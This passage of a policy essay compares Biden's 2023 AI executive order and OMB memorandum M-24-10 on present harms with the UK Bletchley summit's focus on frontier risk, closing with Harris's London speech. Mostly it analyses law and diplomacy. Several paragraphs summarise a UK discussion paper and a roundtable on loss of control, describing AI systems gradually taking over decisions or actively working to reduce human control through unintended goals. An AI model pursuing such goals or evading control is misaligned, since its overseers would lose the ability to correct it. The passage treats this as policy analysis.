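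If a landlord's screening tool rejected 40 of every 100 Black applicants and 20 of every 100 white ones, the gap would be enough to begin a case but not to decide it. The landlord could reply that the score serves a legitimate purpose, such as predicting unpaid rent. The applicant would then have to show that a less discriminatory method would also serve that purpose. A score that ignored government housing vouchers, which pay much of a tenant's rent, would be open to challenge at this stage.

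Renters made a similar argument in a 2022 Massachusetts lawsuit against SafeRent Solutions, a tenant-screening company. They alleged that its scores discriminated against Black and Hispanic applicants with housing vouchers. SafeRent denied wrongdoing but settled for about $2.3 million and agreed to change how it screened voucher holders. A federal judge approved the settlement in November 2024. The case began before the order and did not depend on it.

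A company training a model above the compute threshold had to report to the Commerce Department whether or not anyone complained. Under the Defense Production Act, the penalty for wilfully refusing was a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. This was small for a company able to train such a model, and SafeRent's settlement was more than two hundred times the maximum fine.

The reporting duty was stronger mainly because the company had to report without anyone filing a complaint. A rejected tenant must find out that software contributed to the refusal, then pay a lawyer or persuade an agency to investigate. But a tenant who wins can get money and a change to the tool, whereas Biden's reporting duty could not make a developer change anything.

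Outsiders could also more easily check what the housing department had done. Stanford HAI's tracker marked a requirement as implemented only if there was public evidence beyond the White House's announcements. Its last update, in June 2024, still listed the reporting duty as "in progress", partly because the Commerce Department had not disclosed which companies had to report.

### Lenders, consumers, patients and students

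Section 7.3(b) encouraged the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Housing Finance Agency to consider making mortgage firms check their lending models and automated property valuations for bias. In mid-2024 these two agencies and four other regulators adopted a rule that requires quality controls on automated valuations, including controls against discrimination. Biden's encouragement deserves little credit for the rule, because Congress had required it in 2010 and the regulators had proposed it before he signed the order.

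Fraud is the first harm listed in section 1, but the order gave no cabinet department a deadline for dealing with fraud against consumers. Section 8(a) left this to the independent regulators. The nearest equivalent was the Treasury's 150-day deadline to report on how banks should manage AI-related cybersecurity risks. The Treasury published the report in March 2024, and the White House presented it as covering fraud as well.

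Section 8(e) only encouraged the Federal Communications Commission to act against AI-assisted robocalls, but in February 2024 the commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 statute that restricts robocalls. A few weeks earlier, voters in New Hampshire had received calls that imitated Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary.

In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement that barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The commission had alleged that the company's system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Both agencies used existing powers, and both decisions were binding, unlike the guidance.

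The order gave the Department of Health and Human Services more detailed instructions. The department had 90 days to set up a task force, which then had a year to write a strategic plan. By October 2024 the department also had to establish an "AI safety program" to collect reports of clinical errors caused by AI, including harm to patients through bias. A hospital whose software missed cases of sepsis could have learned from the program, though its recommendations would have been informal.

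Section 8(b) also required the department to consider ways to help health providers comply with discrimination law. In April 2024 the department went much further, issuing a regulation under the Affordable Care Act. Hospitals and insurers that receive federal money must make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination from software that supports decisions about patients' care. This was probably the strongest rule on present harms in the private sector to appear while the order was in force, but the department had proposed it in 2022, the year before the order.

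The provisions on transport and education were milder. The Secretary of Transportation had to ask advisory bodies about the safe use of AI and explore its effects on self-driving vehicles. The Secretary of Education had a year to develop resources on the safe and non-discriminatory use of AI, including a toolkit for school leaders that covered human review of AI decisions. The department published the toolkit in October 2024.

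### Fabricated images and the sequence of deadlines

The steps in section 4.5, on AI-generated content, had to be taken in sequence. The Commerce Department's report on labelling and intimate deepfakes was due by 26 June 2024. The guidance was due within another 180 days, by 23 December at the latest, and the White House budget office then had 180 more days to issue labelling instructions for agencies. Stanford HAI calculated that these instructions could have come as late as 21 June 2025, five months after Biden's term ended.

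NIST published a draft overview of labelling and detection techniques in April 2024 and a final version that November. The overview offered technical advice to the makers of image generators, but it gave a woman whose classmate had fabricated a sexual image of her no right to have the picture taken down. The order's final step on synthetic content would not have helped her either, because it was meant to maintain public confidence in official government content.

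### OMB memorandum M-24-10

Biden had much more control over AI that the government used. Section 10.1(b) gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and management, 150 days to issue rules for agencies' use of AI. The rules had to include minimum practices, drawn where appropriate from two voluntary documents, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and NIST's risk framework. The White House's draft, *AI in Government Memo draft for public review* (2023), appeared within days of the order.

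The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) published the final version, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), on 28 March 2024, the last day allowed. Officials usually call it M-24-10. OMB relied on the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act as well as the order. Its definition of "agency" was broader than the order's, so the memorandum applied to the independent regulators' own use of AI.

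Two categories of AI came under the minimum practices. Rights-impacting AI is AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision about a specific person or organisation, where the decision has a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on one of three things:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- equal opportunities, for example in education, housing, credit or employment
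- access to critical government services, such as health care or public housing

Safety-impacting AI is AI whose output could significantly affect the safety of human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Some systems belong to both categories. A diagnostic program in a veterans' hospital could injure patients and also treat some groups worse than others.

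An appendix to the memorandum lists 14 groups of uses that OMB presumed to be safety-impacting and 14 that it presumed to be rights-impacting. The first list includes the control of dams, electrical grids and nuclear reactors. The second includes hiring, lending, child protection, tenant screening, and face matching and crime forecasting by law enforcement. The memorandum states that no system is "too simple" to be covered, although it excludes software that only follows rules written by people. By contrast, the compute threshold in section 4.2 of the order exempted practically every system then in use.

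Suppose a federal agency wants to use a model to flag disability claims as possibly fraudulent, which is on the list of rights-impacting uses. The agency would first have to write an impact assessment covering the model's purpose, its expected benefits, the people it could harm and the quality of its data. It would also have to test the model in realistic conditions, and officials who had not helped develop the model would have to review the results. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency was not supposed to use the model.

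For both categories, OMB required agencies to monitor a model once it was in use, review its risks at least once a year, train the staff who relied on it and decide where a human had to intervene. Agencies also had to describe the model publicly in plain language, within limits for sensitive law enforcement information.

An agency using rights-impacting AI had six further duties. It had to check whether the model's accuracy differed significantly between demographic groups, and stop using the model for decisions if it could not adequately reduce a risk of unlawful discrimination. It had to consult affected communities and keep monitoring for discrimination after launch. It also had to notify anyone the model had harmed and, where practicable, provide human review of the decision.

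The sixth duty was to let people opt out of the AI in favour of a human. DataGuidance, a regulatory news service, reported that, according to the White House's announcement, air travellers would be able to decline facial recognition at security checkpoints. But the claimant in the example could not opt out, because OMB exempted AI used solely to detect fraud. People whom a government system wrongly flags for fraud are among those with most to lose from an error, though an agency would understandably not want actual fraudsters to opt out.

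Agencies had to follow all these practices by 1 December 2024 or stop using the AI until they did. OMB could, however, grant a non-renewable extension of up to one year for a particular use. An agency's own Chief AI Officer could also decide that a listed use did not meet the definition, or waive a practice if following it would increase risks overall or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

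The order had also made the Chief AI Officer responsible for promoting AI innovation in the agency, so the official who could grant waivers had a reason to want the project to go ahead. OMB limited this power by requiring the officer to make the decision personally, base it on a written risk assessment, report it to OMB within 30 days and reconfirm it every year. The agency normally had to publish a summary of the decision with the reasons for it.

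The exemptions for security were wider, since OMB's memorandum did not cover AI in national security systems and its minimum practices did not apply to the intelligence agencies. Biden had reserved military and intelligence uses for a separate national security memorandum under section 4.8. OMB only made recommendations about purchasing, although agencies had to apply the minimum practices to systems they bought. For instance, it encouraged agencies buying generative AI to ask suppliers for the results of red-teaming for discriminatory outputs, which section 4.2's interim list had left out.

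In December 2024, agencies published their first inventories under the new rules, listing more than 1,700 uses of AI and classing 227 of them as rights-impacting or safety-impacting. OMB had granted extensions for many of these sensitive systems, so they did not yet have to comply seven weeks before the change of president. The Trump administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025, after the rules had been in full operation for only about four months.

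### What civil rights groups asked for

In 2023, civil rights groups mainly asked Biden to make the Blueprint binding on federal agencies. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of national organisations, made this case to the White House that summer with the Center for American Progress and others. In October, a group of Democrats in Congress, led by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Pramila Jayapal, asked Biden to put the Blueprint's principles into the order.

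The groups got much of what they asked for. Section 10 and M-24-10 turned testing, notice, human review and protection from discrimination into requirements for civilian agencies. The groups did not get binding limits on the police. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) welcomed the order's breadth but criticised Biden for postponing protections against law enforcement's use of AI. The criticism was fair about local police, since section 7.1 produced only a report. Federal law enforcement later came under M-24-10, subject to the exceptions for national security.

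In its statement on the memorandum, the ACLU called the broad definition of rights-impacting AI necessary because AI was already affecting access to jobs, housing, credit and education. It considered the new transparency about waivers an important improvement, but it also saw gaps and called on policymakers to fill them.

### Whether the present-harm provisions were weaker

The order's provisions on present harms covered more policy areas than those on catastrophic risk, but did not clearly contain more requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* lists eight policy areas, with one for safety and security and one each for workers, civil rights and consumers. By Stanford HAI's figures, section 4, on safety and security, had 30 of the order's 150 requirements. About 50 fell outside sections 4, 5 and 10, and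 these included requirements on privacy, foreign affairs and other matters as well as those in sections 6, 7 and 8, on workers, civil rights and consumers. The present-harm provisions are commonly described as longer but weaker, but they were clearly longer only if section 10 counts among them, and many of that section's requirements are about recruitment.

The stronger evidence that these provisions were weak is what they required and of whom. Section 4.2 imposed new requirements on companies, while sections 6 to 8 mostly required officials to write documents about companies' existing obligations, or encouraged regulators to consider acting. In section 4, Biden also told officials to take steps to "mandate" safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, but he gave no comparable instruction about guidelines on hiring or housing.

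Defenders of the order can reply that its guidance rested on statutes that carried penalties. The SafeRent and Rite Aid cases support them, because in both a company had to change its practices, which section 4.2 could not have required. Biden had less need to create new duties on discrimination and deceptive trade practices, because Congress had passed good laws against both long before, whereas hardly any law dealt specifically with dangerous AI models.

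This reply is right about the law but overstates the order's effect. The statutes would have been just as enforceable without the order, and the regulators' strongest actions had begun earlier or used powers that did not depend on it. In the private sector, the order mainly added advice and coordination, which may have made enforcement more likely. A later administration can also easily withdraw guidance.

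M-24-10 is the main exception. It was new, had a deadline, and required agencies to stop using systems that did not comply. Section 4.2 contained no such requirement, so the protections against present harms from the government's own AI were stronger than anything Biden imposed on the developers of the most capable models. Those protections did not extend to private landlords, employers and lenders, who make most of the decisions about housing, jobs and credit.

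## How the Bletchley summit set its scope and what it agreed

The Bletchley summit lasted two days, so it had less room than Biden's long executive order, which could cover both present harms and catastrophic risk and assign each to a different department. By late September 2023, Sunak's officials had decided to spend most of the summit on catastrophic risk. They explained why in their introduction for participants.

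### From a broad definition to two risks

The UK government acknowledged that AI safety had no universally agreed definition and proposed a very broad one to start from, the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI. These harms could be deliberate or accidental, could affect one person or the whole world, and could be physical, psychological or economic. The definition would cover a bank's software wrongly refusing someone a loan.

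The government then limited the summit to frontier AI and a few narrow (single-task) systems that might have dangerous capabilities. Within frontier AI, it focused on misuse and loss of control. Its examples of misuse were biological attacks, cyberattacks, the development of dangerous technologies and interference with critical systems.

If a local council's old scoring program wrongly stopped people's benefits, the harm would be outside the summit's focus because the program is not frontier AI. GPT-4 is frontier AI, but if an employer used it to rank job applicants and it marked down people with foreign names, the harm would be bias, which was also outside the focus. If someone got GPT-4 to help culture a pathogen, the harm would be within the focus. Fraud and fabricated sexual images are also deliberate misuse, but the government did not mention them here, so it was evidently selecting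 harms by scale as well as by the user's intent.

The government presented its two risks as among the few harms "most likely to be realised at the frontier". This is a good reason to include biological weapons, since an old scoring program cannot help anyone make one, but a poor reason to leave out misinformation, because the frontier models of 2023 were unusually good at producing fluent text cheaply.

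The term "frontier AI" was controversial. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* traced it to a paper that OpenAI published in July 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft then adopted it for their new industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body for data and AI, called it "an undefinable moving-target term" that shielded existing models from regulation. His objection fits the companies' definition better than the British one. The companies meant models that exceed the most advanced existing ones, which excludes every product already on the market. The British definition included GPT-4 because it covered models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. But most of the systems already harming people were far behind the frontier on either definition.

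### Whether other forums covered the rest

The UK government listed misinformation, bias and discrimination, and mass automation as wider societal risks, and denied that it was minimising them. It argued that existing international processes and each country's own policies could address them best, and that the summit should complement this work rather than duplicate it. That is a sensible principle for a short meeting, but whether it justified the summit's scope depends on what other forums were doing about these risks in 2023.

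The case was strongest for bias and discrimination. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, was negotiating the first intergovernmental treaty on AI, which would cover human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Negotiators finished the text in 2024. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, and the EU was in the last months of negotiating its AI Act. On misinformation, the G7 countries had committed to projects on disinformation and election integrity as part of the Hiroshima AI Process, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The same summary mentions no comparable initiative on mass automation. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was studying AI's effects on employment, but this was research rather than policy.

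Little of this work was binding. The UNESCO and OECD recommendations and the G7's principles and code of conduct were voluntary, and the treaty was unfinished. A government could truthfully say that other forums were dealing with bias, but none of them had yet given people outside the EU new rights.

Membership was another weakness. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identified nine countries at Bletchley that did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that sponsors research on responsible AI. They were China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. Only Ukraine belonged to the Council of Europe. For the other eight, the main international text on AI and human rights was UNESCO's voluntary recommendation, so the summit was a rare chance to discuss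 discrimination with them.

British officials justified the summit by pointing out that the G7, which was also working on advanced AI, did not include China. This was a fair argument for frontier risk, where the government accepted some duplication so that a wider group of countries could discuss it. The same argument could have justified discussing bias. The government's better argument for focusing on frontier risk was that bias had received years of international attention by 2023, while the dangers of frontier models had received very little. This supports giving frontier risk most of the summit's time, but not necessarily nearly all of it.

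The claim about domestic policy was weaker. The government pointed to its AI white paper of March 2023, which asked existing regulators to apply principles within their own fields. Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law at Newcastle University, replied that the white paper "makes no regulatory changes" (Infosecurity Magazine). After the King's Speech set out the government's planned laws that November, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told a committee of MPs not to expect an AI bill in that parliamentary session (UK Parliament). In other evidence to MPs, Donelan argued that rushing to legislate would help nobody, and the committee's chair described the white paper's plan as a narrow duty on regulators to have regard to the government's principles (UK Parliament).

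The government was right that domestic law dealt with some of the harms left out of the summit, but it overstated what the white paper was adding. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits employers and service providers from discriminating, whether or not they use software to do it. The Online Safety Act, which became law on 26 October 2023, made it a crime in England and Wales to share intimate images of people without their consent, including fabricated images.

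### The discussion paper of 25 October

On 25 October, a week before the summit, the UK government published *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper with separate sections on societal harms, misuse and loss of control. It describes the societal risks at some length. The experts who commented on the paper included Bengio and Christiano, who were worried about catastrophic risk, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for his scepticism about exaggerated claims for AI.

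Under societal harms, the officials discussed false information, jobs and bias. They said developers usually cannot fix bias by removing race and gender from the training data, because a model can infer both from names, locations and other details. They also warned of a loop in which new models learn from biased online text that older models generated. People who suspect that a model's output was unfair to them will find it hard to prove, because even the developers cannot easily trace how the model produced it. On jobs, the officials cited studies that found IT, finance and law most exposed to disruption.

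The officials suggested that discrimination caused by a biased model is a kind of alignment problem, because the model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend, and researchers usually discuss it in connection with loss of control. The officials added that organisations were already using misaligned systems, such as medical algorithms that had misdiagnosed patients in the United States.

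If this is right, some research would help with both present harms and catastrophic risk. A method for finding out why a model gives one answer rather than another could expose a prejudice or a dangerous goal. But a hiring model may copy an employer's past decisions, and the employer may be satisfied with that. Aligning the model more closely with the employer's wishes would then not help a rejected applicant, who needs a law and somebody to enforce it.

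The officials described two ways people might lose control of AI. In the first, organisations gradually hand over more decisions because AI systems are cheaper or more effective than people, until taking the decisions back becomes too difficult. In the second, an AI system actively works to reduce human control. The system would have to be inclined to do this, either because a malicious user had instructed it to or because it had acquired unintended goals. It would also need the ability to succeed against people trying to stop it.

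They were cautious about the likelihood of catastrophic risks and the evidence for them. They wrote that no AI system of the time could survive and copy itself on the internet without help, and described catastrophic loss of control as a "hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". On biological weapons, they noted that studies had not yet checked whether a chatbot offered more help than an ordinary web search. They also acknowledged the view that a focus on loss of control distracts from present harms.

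The paper was not government policy, however, and covered only frontier AI. Its scope included a biased chatbot but not a crude program for screening tenants. It also had only a modest effect on the summit. In its press release for the paper, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, the UK government confirmed that misuse and loss of control remained the focus and promised some discussion of election disruption, bias, crime and online safety.

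### Sunak's case for the focus

Sunak defended his priorities at the Royal Society on 26 October. He quoted the extinction statement from May and told the public that they did not need to lose sleep over the risk. He argued that the worst outcome, however unlikely, would have extremely serious consequences. He also said that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers were themselves giving warnings.

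Even without a figure for the probability, this argument persuasively supports fairly cheap measures. Sunak was offering tests and research, with £100 million for a government taskforce, and a government can find that worthwhile without thinking a catastrophe likely. But he did not show that the risk deserved more attention than harms that were certain. To do so, he would have had to compare his plans with what the same money and two days could have achieved for people AI was already harming.

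The developers' warnings are also hard to assess as evidence. They carry some weight because these companies know their own models best and rarely gain customers by calling their products dangerous. But a large company may benefit from rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, or from a debate that focuses on future models instead of its present ones.

Sunak said he would not rush to regulate because lawmakers did not yet understand the technology, but this reason is weaker for present harms. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, quoted in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on outcomes of UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), pointed out that researchers had studied these harms intensively for a decade and developed many technical and policy solutions. He called the summit's results "a step in the wrong direction" and complained that it had defined safety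 narrowly around existential risk, cybersecurity and terrorism. The government had actually defined safety broadly but chose to discuss only a narrow part of it, which had much the same effect on the agenda.

Sunak mentioned present harms in three places in the speech. He listed fraud and child sexual abuse among the things criminals might use AI for. He also promised that a new AI Safety Institute would examine all the risks, including bias and misinformation, and praised the government's use of AI to "clamp down" on benefit fraud. Amnesty International's *Sunak's AI summit should consider possible discriminatory impact of technology* objected that he had ignored research showing how often such systems discriminate, which was a serious omission in a speech about the dangers of AI.

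### The open letter

On 30 October, the day Biden signed his order, more than 100 organisations and individuals called the summit "a missed opportunity" in an open letter to Sunak. The TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, coordinated the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and Open Rights Group.

The first of the signatories' two complaints was that the summit concentrated on speculation about remote existential risks from systems built by the same companies that now wanted to shape the rules. Meanwhile, they said, people were losing their jobs on an algorithm's decision, being penalised in loan applications for their identity or postcode, and living with biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing. They also said small businesses and artists were being squeezed out as a few large companies gained power.

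The second complaint was that the summit left out the communities and workers whom AI affected most, and that the government had involved civil society only in a "selective and limited" way. The critics wanted these people to have an equal seat at the table. The two complaints are connected, since a meeting with more trade unionists and fewer chief executives would probably have spent more time on workers being fired by algorithms.

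Sunak's critics wrote that dealing successfully with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future risks. This is plausible where both need the same things, such as independent auditors or regulators who can demand a company's records. It is less plausible for biological weapons, because an expert in lending discrimination has no particular skill in judging whether a model could help make one.

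Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* gave the fullest account of the letter's signatories. They included the International Trade Union Confederation, with 191 million members in 167 countries and territories, and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, with 12.5 million. These figures overlap because the AFL-CIO belongs to the international confederation. Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Mozilla and the Open Data Institute also signed, as did Tabitha Goldstaub, who had chaired the government's own AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge. Signatories like these made it hard for the government to dismiss the letter as uninformed about the technology.

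The organisers were blunter in their own statements. In the Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, Abby Burke argued that British public bodies were already making automated decisions that exposed citizens to error and bias "on a massive scale". Writing for Connected by Data in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, Cantwell-Corn said that AI policymaking needed a rethink in Britain and abroad.

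Early in October, before the letter appeared, Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, had already given the government's answer, that Bletchley Park was a small venue and the organisers wanted a tightly focused meeting. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reported that he expected to divide the places roughly between ministers, company heads, academics and civil society. Officials also pointed to the preparatory events and Donelan's round table with civil society groups. Donelan later wrote that the views gathered before the summit had helped shape its discussions (UK government).

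The size of the venue explains how many people came, but not who they were. About 150 took part, 50% more than Clifford had planned, so the limit was not rigid. Some critics attended, including Amba Kak, who led the AI Now Institute, one of the signatories. But most of the civil society groups that came to London met at the British Library, according to CSIS. The AI Fringe, a separate series of events, aimed to include a wider range of people. It could broaden the public debate, but its participants had no part in negotiating the Declaration.

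### The text of the Declaration

The agreed text, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), has ten paragraphs and begins with AI's opportunities. In paragraph 1, the signatories affirm that people should design, develop and use AI safely and in a way that is "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". They also welcome international work to protect human rights.

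Paragraph 2 of the Bletchley Declaration notes that AI is already in use in housing, employment, transport, education, health, accessibility and justice. A civil rights lawyer concerned about AI would list nearly the same areas, but the signatories went on to describe the good that AI could do in public services, science and the fight against climate change.

In paragraph 3, the signatories wrote that AI poses significant risks, including in those areas of daily life. They said that human rights, fairness, accountability, human oversight, bias mitigation, privacy, data protection and AI's ability to produce deceptive content all need attention. They called these issues "critically important" and affirmed that it is necessary and urgent to address them, but they did not agree who should do so, or when. The only action they took in the paragraph was to welcome the work of other forums.

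Paragraph 4 covers two risks from frontier AI, intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control", and attributes both partly to nobody fully understanding what these models can do. The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier systems that amplify risks such as disinformation. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and called it "especially urgent" to better understand the risks and how to deal with them, whereas they described the present harms in paragraph 3 only as urgent.

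Paragraph 5 of the declaration contains the main compromise. The signatories resolve to cooperate on "the broad range of risks" through existing forums, which commits them to some work on present harms but nothing new. They promise more on frontier risk, where they will intensify their cooperation, extend it to other countries and hold further summits. They also agree that each country may classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws.

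In paragraph 6 of the declaration, the signatories say that everyone from governments to universities has a role in AI safety, and they support helping developing countries. In paragraph 7, they place a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on companies that develop frontier AI, and encourage them to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The declaration does not assign a similar responsibility to the landlords, employers and police forces that use AI.

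In paragraph 8, the signatories set an agenda for future work that is expressly about frontier risk. They will build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and each country will develop policies suited to them, including safety tests, public expertise and greater openness from developers. In paragraph 9 they support an international research network on frontier AI safety, and in paragraph 10 they promise continued dialogue, more frontier research and another meeting in 2024. The agenda does not include bias, privacy or the other issues in paragraph 3, although the signatories had just called them critically important.

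The declaration does not mention several present harms by name. It omits "discrimination", although "bias mitigation" and "fairness" partly cover it, and it also omits "fraud", "worker", "police", "surveillance" and "deepfake". Of the terms associated with catastrophic risk, it omits "existential", "extinction" and "weapon", and uses "catastrophic" once. These omissions are weak evidence of what governments cared about, because negotiators often remove whatever one delegation dislikes. Some signatories would probably have resisted a reference to surveillance, and others may have thought extinction too speculative for a diplomatic text.

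Critics who called the summit a meeting about existential risk described Sunak's speech more accurately than the Declaration, whose signatories did not claim that AI might end humanity. But the signatories did choose catastrophic risk as the subject of their future work, and that choice had more effect than the Declaration's wording.

### The roundtables and the chair's summary

Participants went further in discussion than their governments did in the joint text. On the first day they held eight roundtables, four on risks and four on what different groups should do about them. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) gives a short account of each, which Britain published as chair of the summit rather than as a statement of its own policy.

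The roundtable on misuse concluded that GPT-4 and similar models made it "slightly easier" for unskilled attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological or chemical weapons, and that the risk would grow. The roundtable on unpredictable advances shared the concern Alstott had raised in the Senate about open-weight models.

Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, chaired the third roundtable, on loss of control. Participants found that the models of 2023 posed no existential risk. The models were fairly easy to control because they needed human prompts, usually failed at long-term plans and could do little in the physical world. It was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that substantially escaped human control, but the evidence could not rule out an existential threat from future models. Participants thought that tighter restrictions, or even a pause in some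 kinds of frontier development, might be suitable in the near term, a stronger position than any in the Declaration.

Marietje Schaake of Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the fourth roundtable, on the effects of frontier AI on society. Its participants concluded that existing frontier models posed societal risks that were "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". They used "existential" to describe threats to the survival of institutions and rights, while the roundtable on loss of control had used it for threats to humanity as a whole. Harris broadened the word's meaning in a similar way in London the same day.

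Participants in Schaake's roundtable wanted governments to clarify how existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property apply to AI, to test models in the settings where people use them, and to set an example through what they buy. Little of this required new science, except for the tests, which supports Mittelstadt's point that officials already had many of the tools they needed to address present harms.

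One of the eight roundtables covered societal harms. The programme of 16 October listed bias among that roundtable's subjects (UK government), but the description printed with the summaries leaves it out, and the summary mentions "societal bias" only as a problem that AI might help to solve. The omission may be an accident of editing, and a reference to fairness and equality covers similar concerns.

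The strongest support for addressing present harms came in the chair's summary of 2 November. In it, Britain reported that participants wanted governments to tackle the harms of current AI with the same energy and urgency as risks at the frontier. They were concerned about false stories during elections, damage to people's reputations, crime, inequality and discrimination. Many thought governments had to deal with these problems at the same time.

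Elsewhere in the same document, Britain reported that participants had found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing". It also softened the conclusion of Schaake's roundtable, changing "existential threat" to "urgent threat" and attributing it to "suggestions" from participants. Britain reported that participants disagreed about which risks should come first but considered work on frontier and existing risks "not mutually exclusive". This is hard to dispute in principle, but it leaves open whether the two kinds of work compete for the same money and staff.

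The summary's call to treat existing harms with equal urgency had little authority, because Britain wrote the summary alone and the other governments did not sign it. A week later, in the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ministers repeated that misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability were particularly pressing. They mentioned disinformation and inequality but left out the call for equal urgency.

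### Testing, the AI Safety Institute and the science report

The summit had three main practical results. On 2 November, a number of countries and the leading developers agreed that governments should be involved in testing the next generation of models before release. The countries promised to develop their own capacity for testing and research "depending on their circumstances", and the companies promised to support independent tests of their next models. No government gained the power to inspect a model without the developer's consent, or to stop the release of a model that failed testing.

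Some participants suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a basis in law, and that governments might treat models above a certain level of capability as dangerous until the developer had shown otherwise. Others proposed testing models early in training. The participants left all these ideas for later summits.

The testing plan mainly addressed catastrophic risk. It covered the next generation of frontier models, so it could not help someone whom a landlord's existing software had already rejected. It did give governments a chance to learn about dangerous capabilities before the public had access to them. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* (2023) defended this kind of early action by comparing AI to the internet, whose designers had neglected security at the start. The comparison works well for cyberattacks, where engineers have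 spent decades repairing early mistakes. It is less helpful for deciding whether to focus on present harms or catastrophic risk, since the builders of hiring and lending software had neglected discrimination in much the same way.

The second result was Britain's AI Safety Institute. The government had set up a Foundation Model Taskforce earlier in 2023 and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. It now made the taskforce permanent as the institute, which Sunak called the first of its kind in the world. The institute was to test models, do research, and share what it learned with other countries.

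The institute's formal remit covered both social harms, such as bias and misinformation, and the most extreme risks, including loss of control. Its first published plans listed four subjects for testing: capabilities that could be used for harm, effects on society, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. But its job was to study advanced models, so most of the software that decided who got a job or a loan was outside its normal work. It was also not a regulator. Biden's order used a statute to make companies report their test results, whereas the British institute depended on developers to give its testers access. The companies at Bletchley agreed to give this access before releasing their frontier models.

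Several observers who disagreed about the summit's focus still valued these arrangements. Helen Margetts, a political scientist who studies how governments use technology, described the agreement on testing and the new safety institutes as "definite progress" in *Professor Helen Margetts shares her insights on the AI Safety Summit*. Her judgement is fair if the comparison is with that spring, when developers alone decided what to test and which results to reveal.

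The third result was the report on the state of the science. Sunak had wanted a global expert panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose member governments approve its main conclusions line by line. He got a smaller, quicker project, in which the British technology department commissioned Bengio to chair a group of academic writers, supported by an advisory panel of representatives from the participating countries. All the countries at the summit, including China, welcomed the plan.

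The report's subject, the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, came from the focus on catastrophic risk. Bengio had also signed both the call for a pause and the statement on extinction, so sceptics had some reason to wonder how he would weigh the evidence. But the commission did not limit his group to misuse and loss of control. The October discussion paper had treated bias, false information and effects on jobs as risks of frontier AI, and the group was free to do the same.

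## Harris's London speech and the question "existential to whom"

Harris came to England for Sunak's summit at Bletchley Park but did not attend its first day, 1 November. That day she spoke for about 15 minutes at the US Embassy in London to about 250 people, including company executives, academics, campaigners and Theresa May, a former British prime minister.

### What Harris said

Harris began by saying that leaders in government, business and civil society have a duty to protect the public from AI's harms and let everyone share its benefits, such as new medicines and better harvests. According to the White House transcript, she then warned of cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and AI-designed biological weapons that could endanger millions of lives. She said people often call these "existential threats" because they could endanger humanity's existence. She called them profound "without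 question" and said they demanded global action.

Even here, Harris used "existential" more loosely than specialists do, since a weapon that killed millions would not necessarily threaten humanity's survival. She also did not mention loss of control, one of the summit's two main topics.

Harris then turned to other threats "that are currently causing harm and which, to many people, also feel existential". She asked whether it is not existential for an elderly man when he loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, or for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs. She asked the same about the family of a young father wrongfully imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, and about democracy when a flood of AI-enabled falsehoods leaves people around the world unable to tell fact from fiction.

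Harris concluded that a definition of AI safety must cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to humanity as a whole and threats to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable people.

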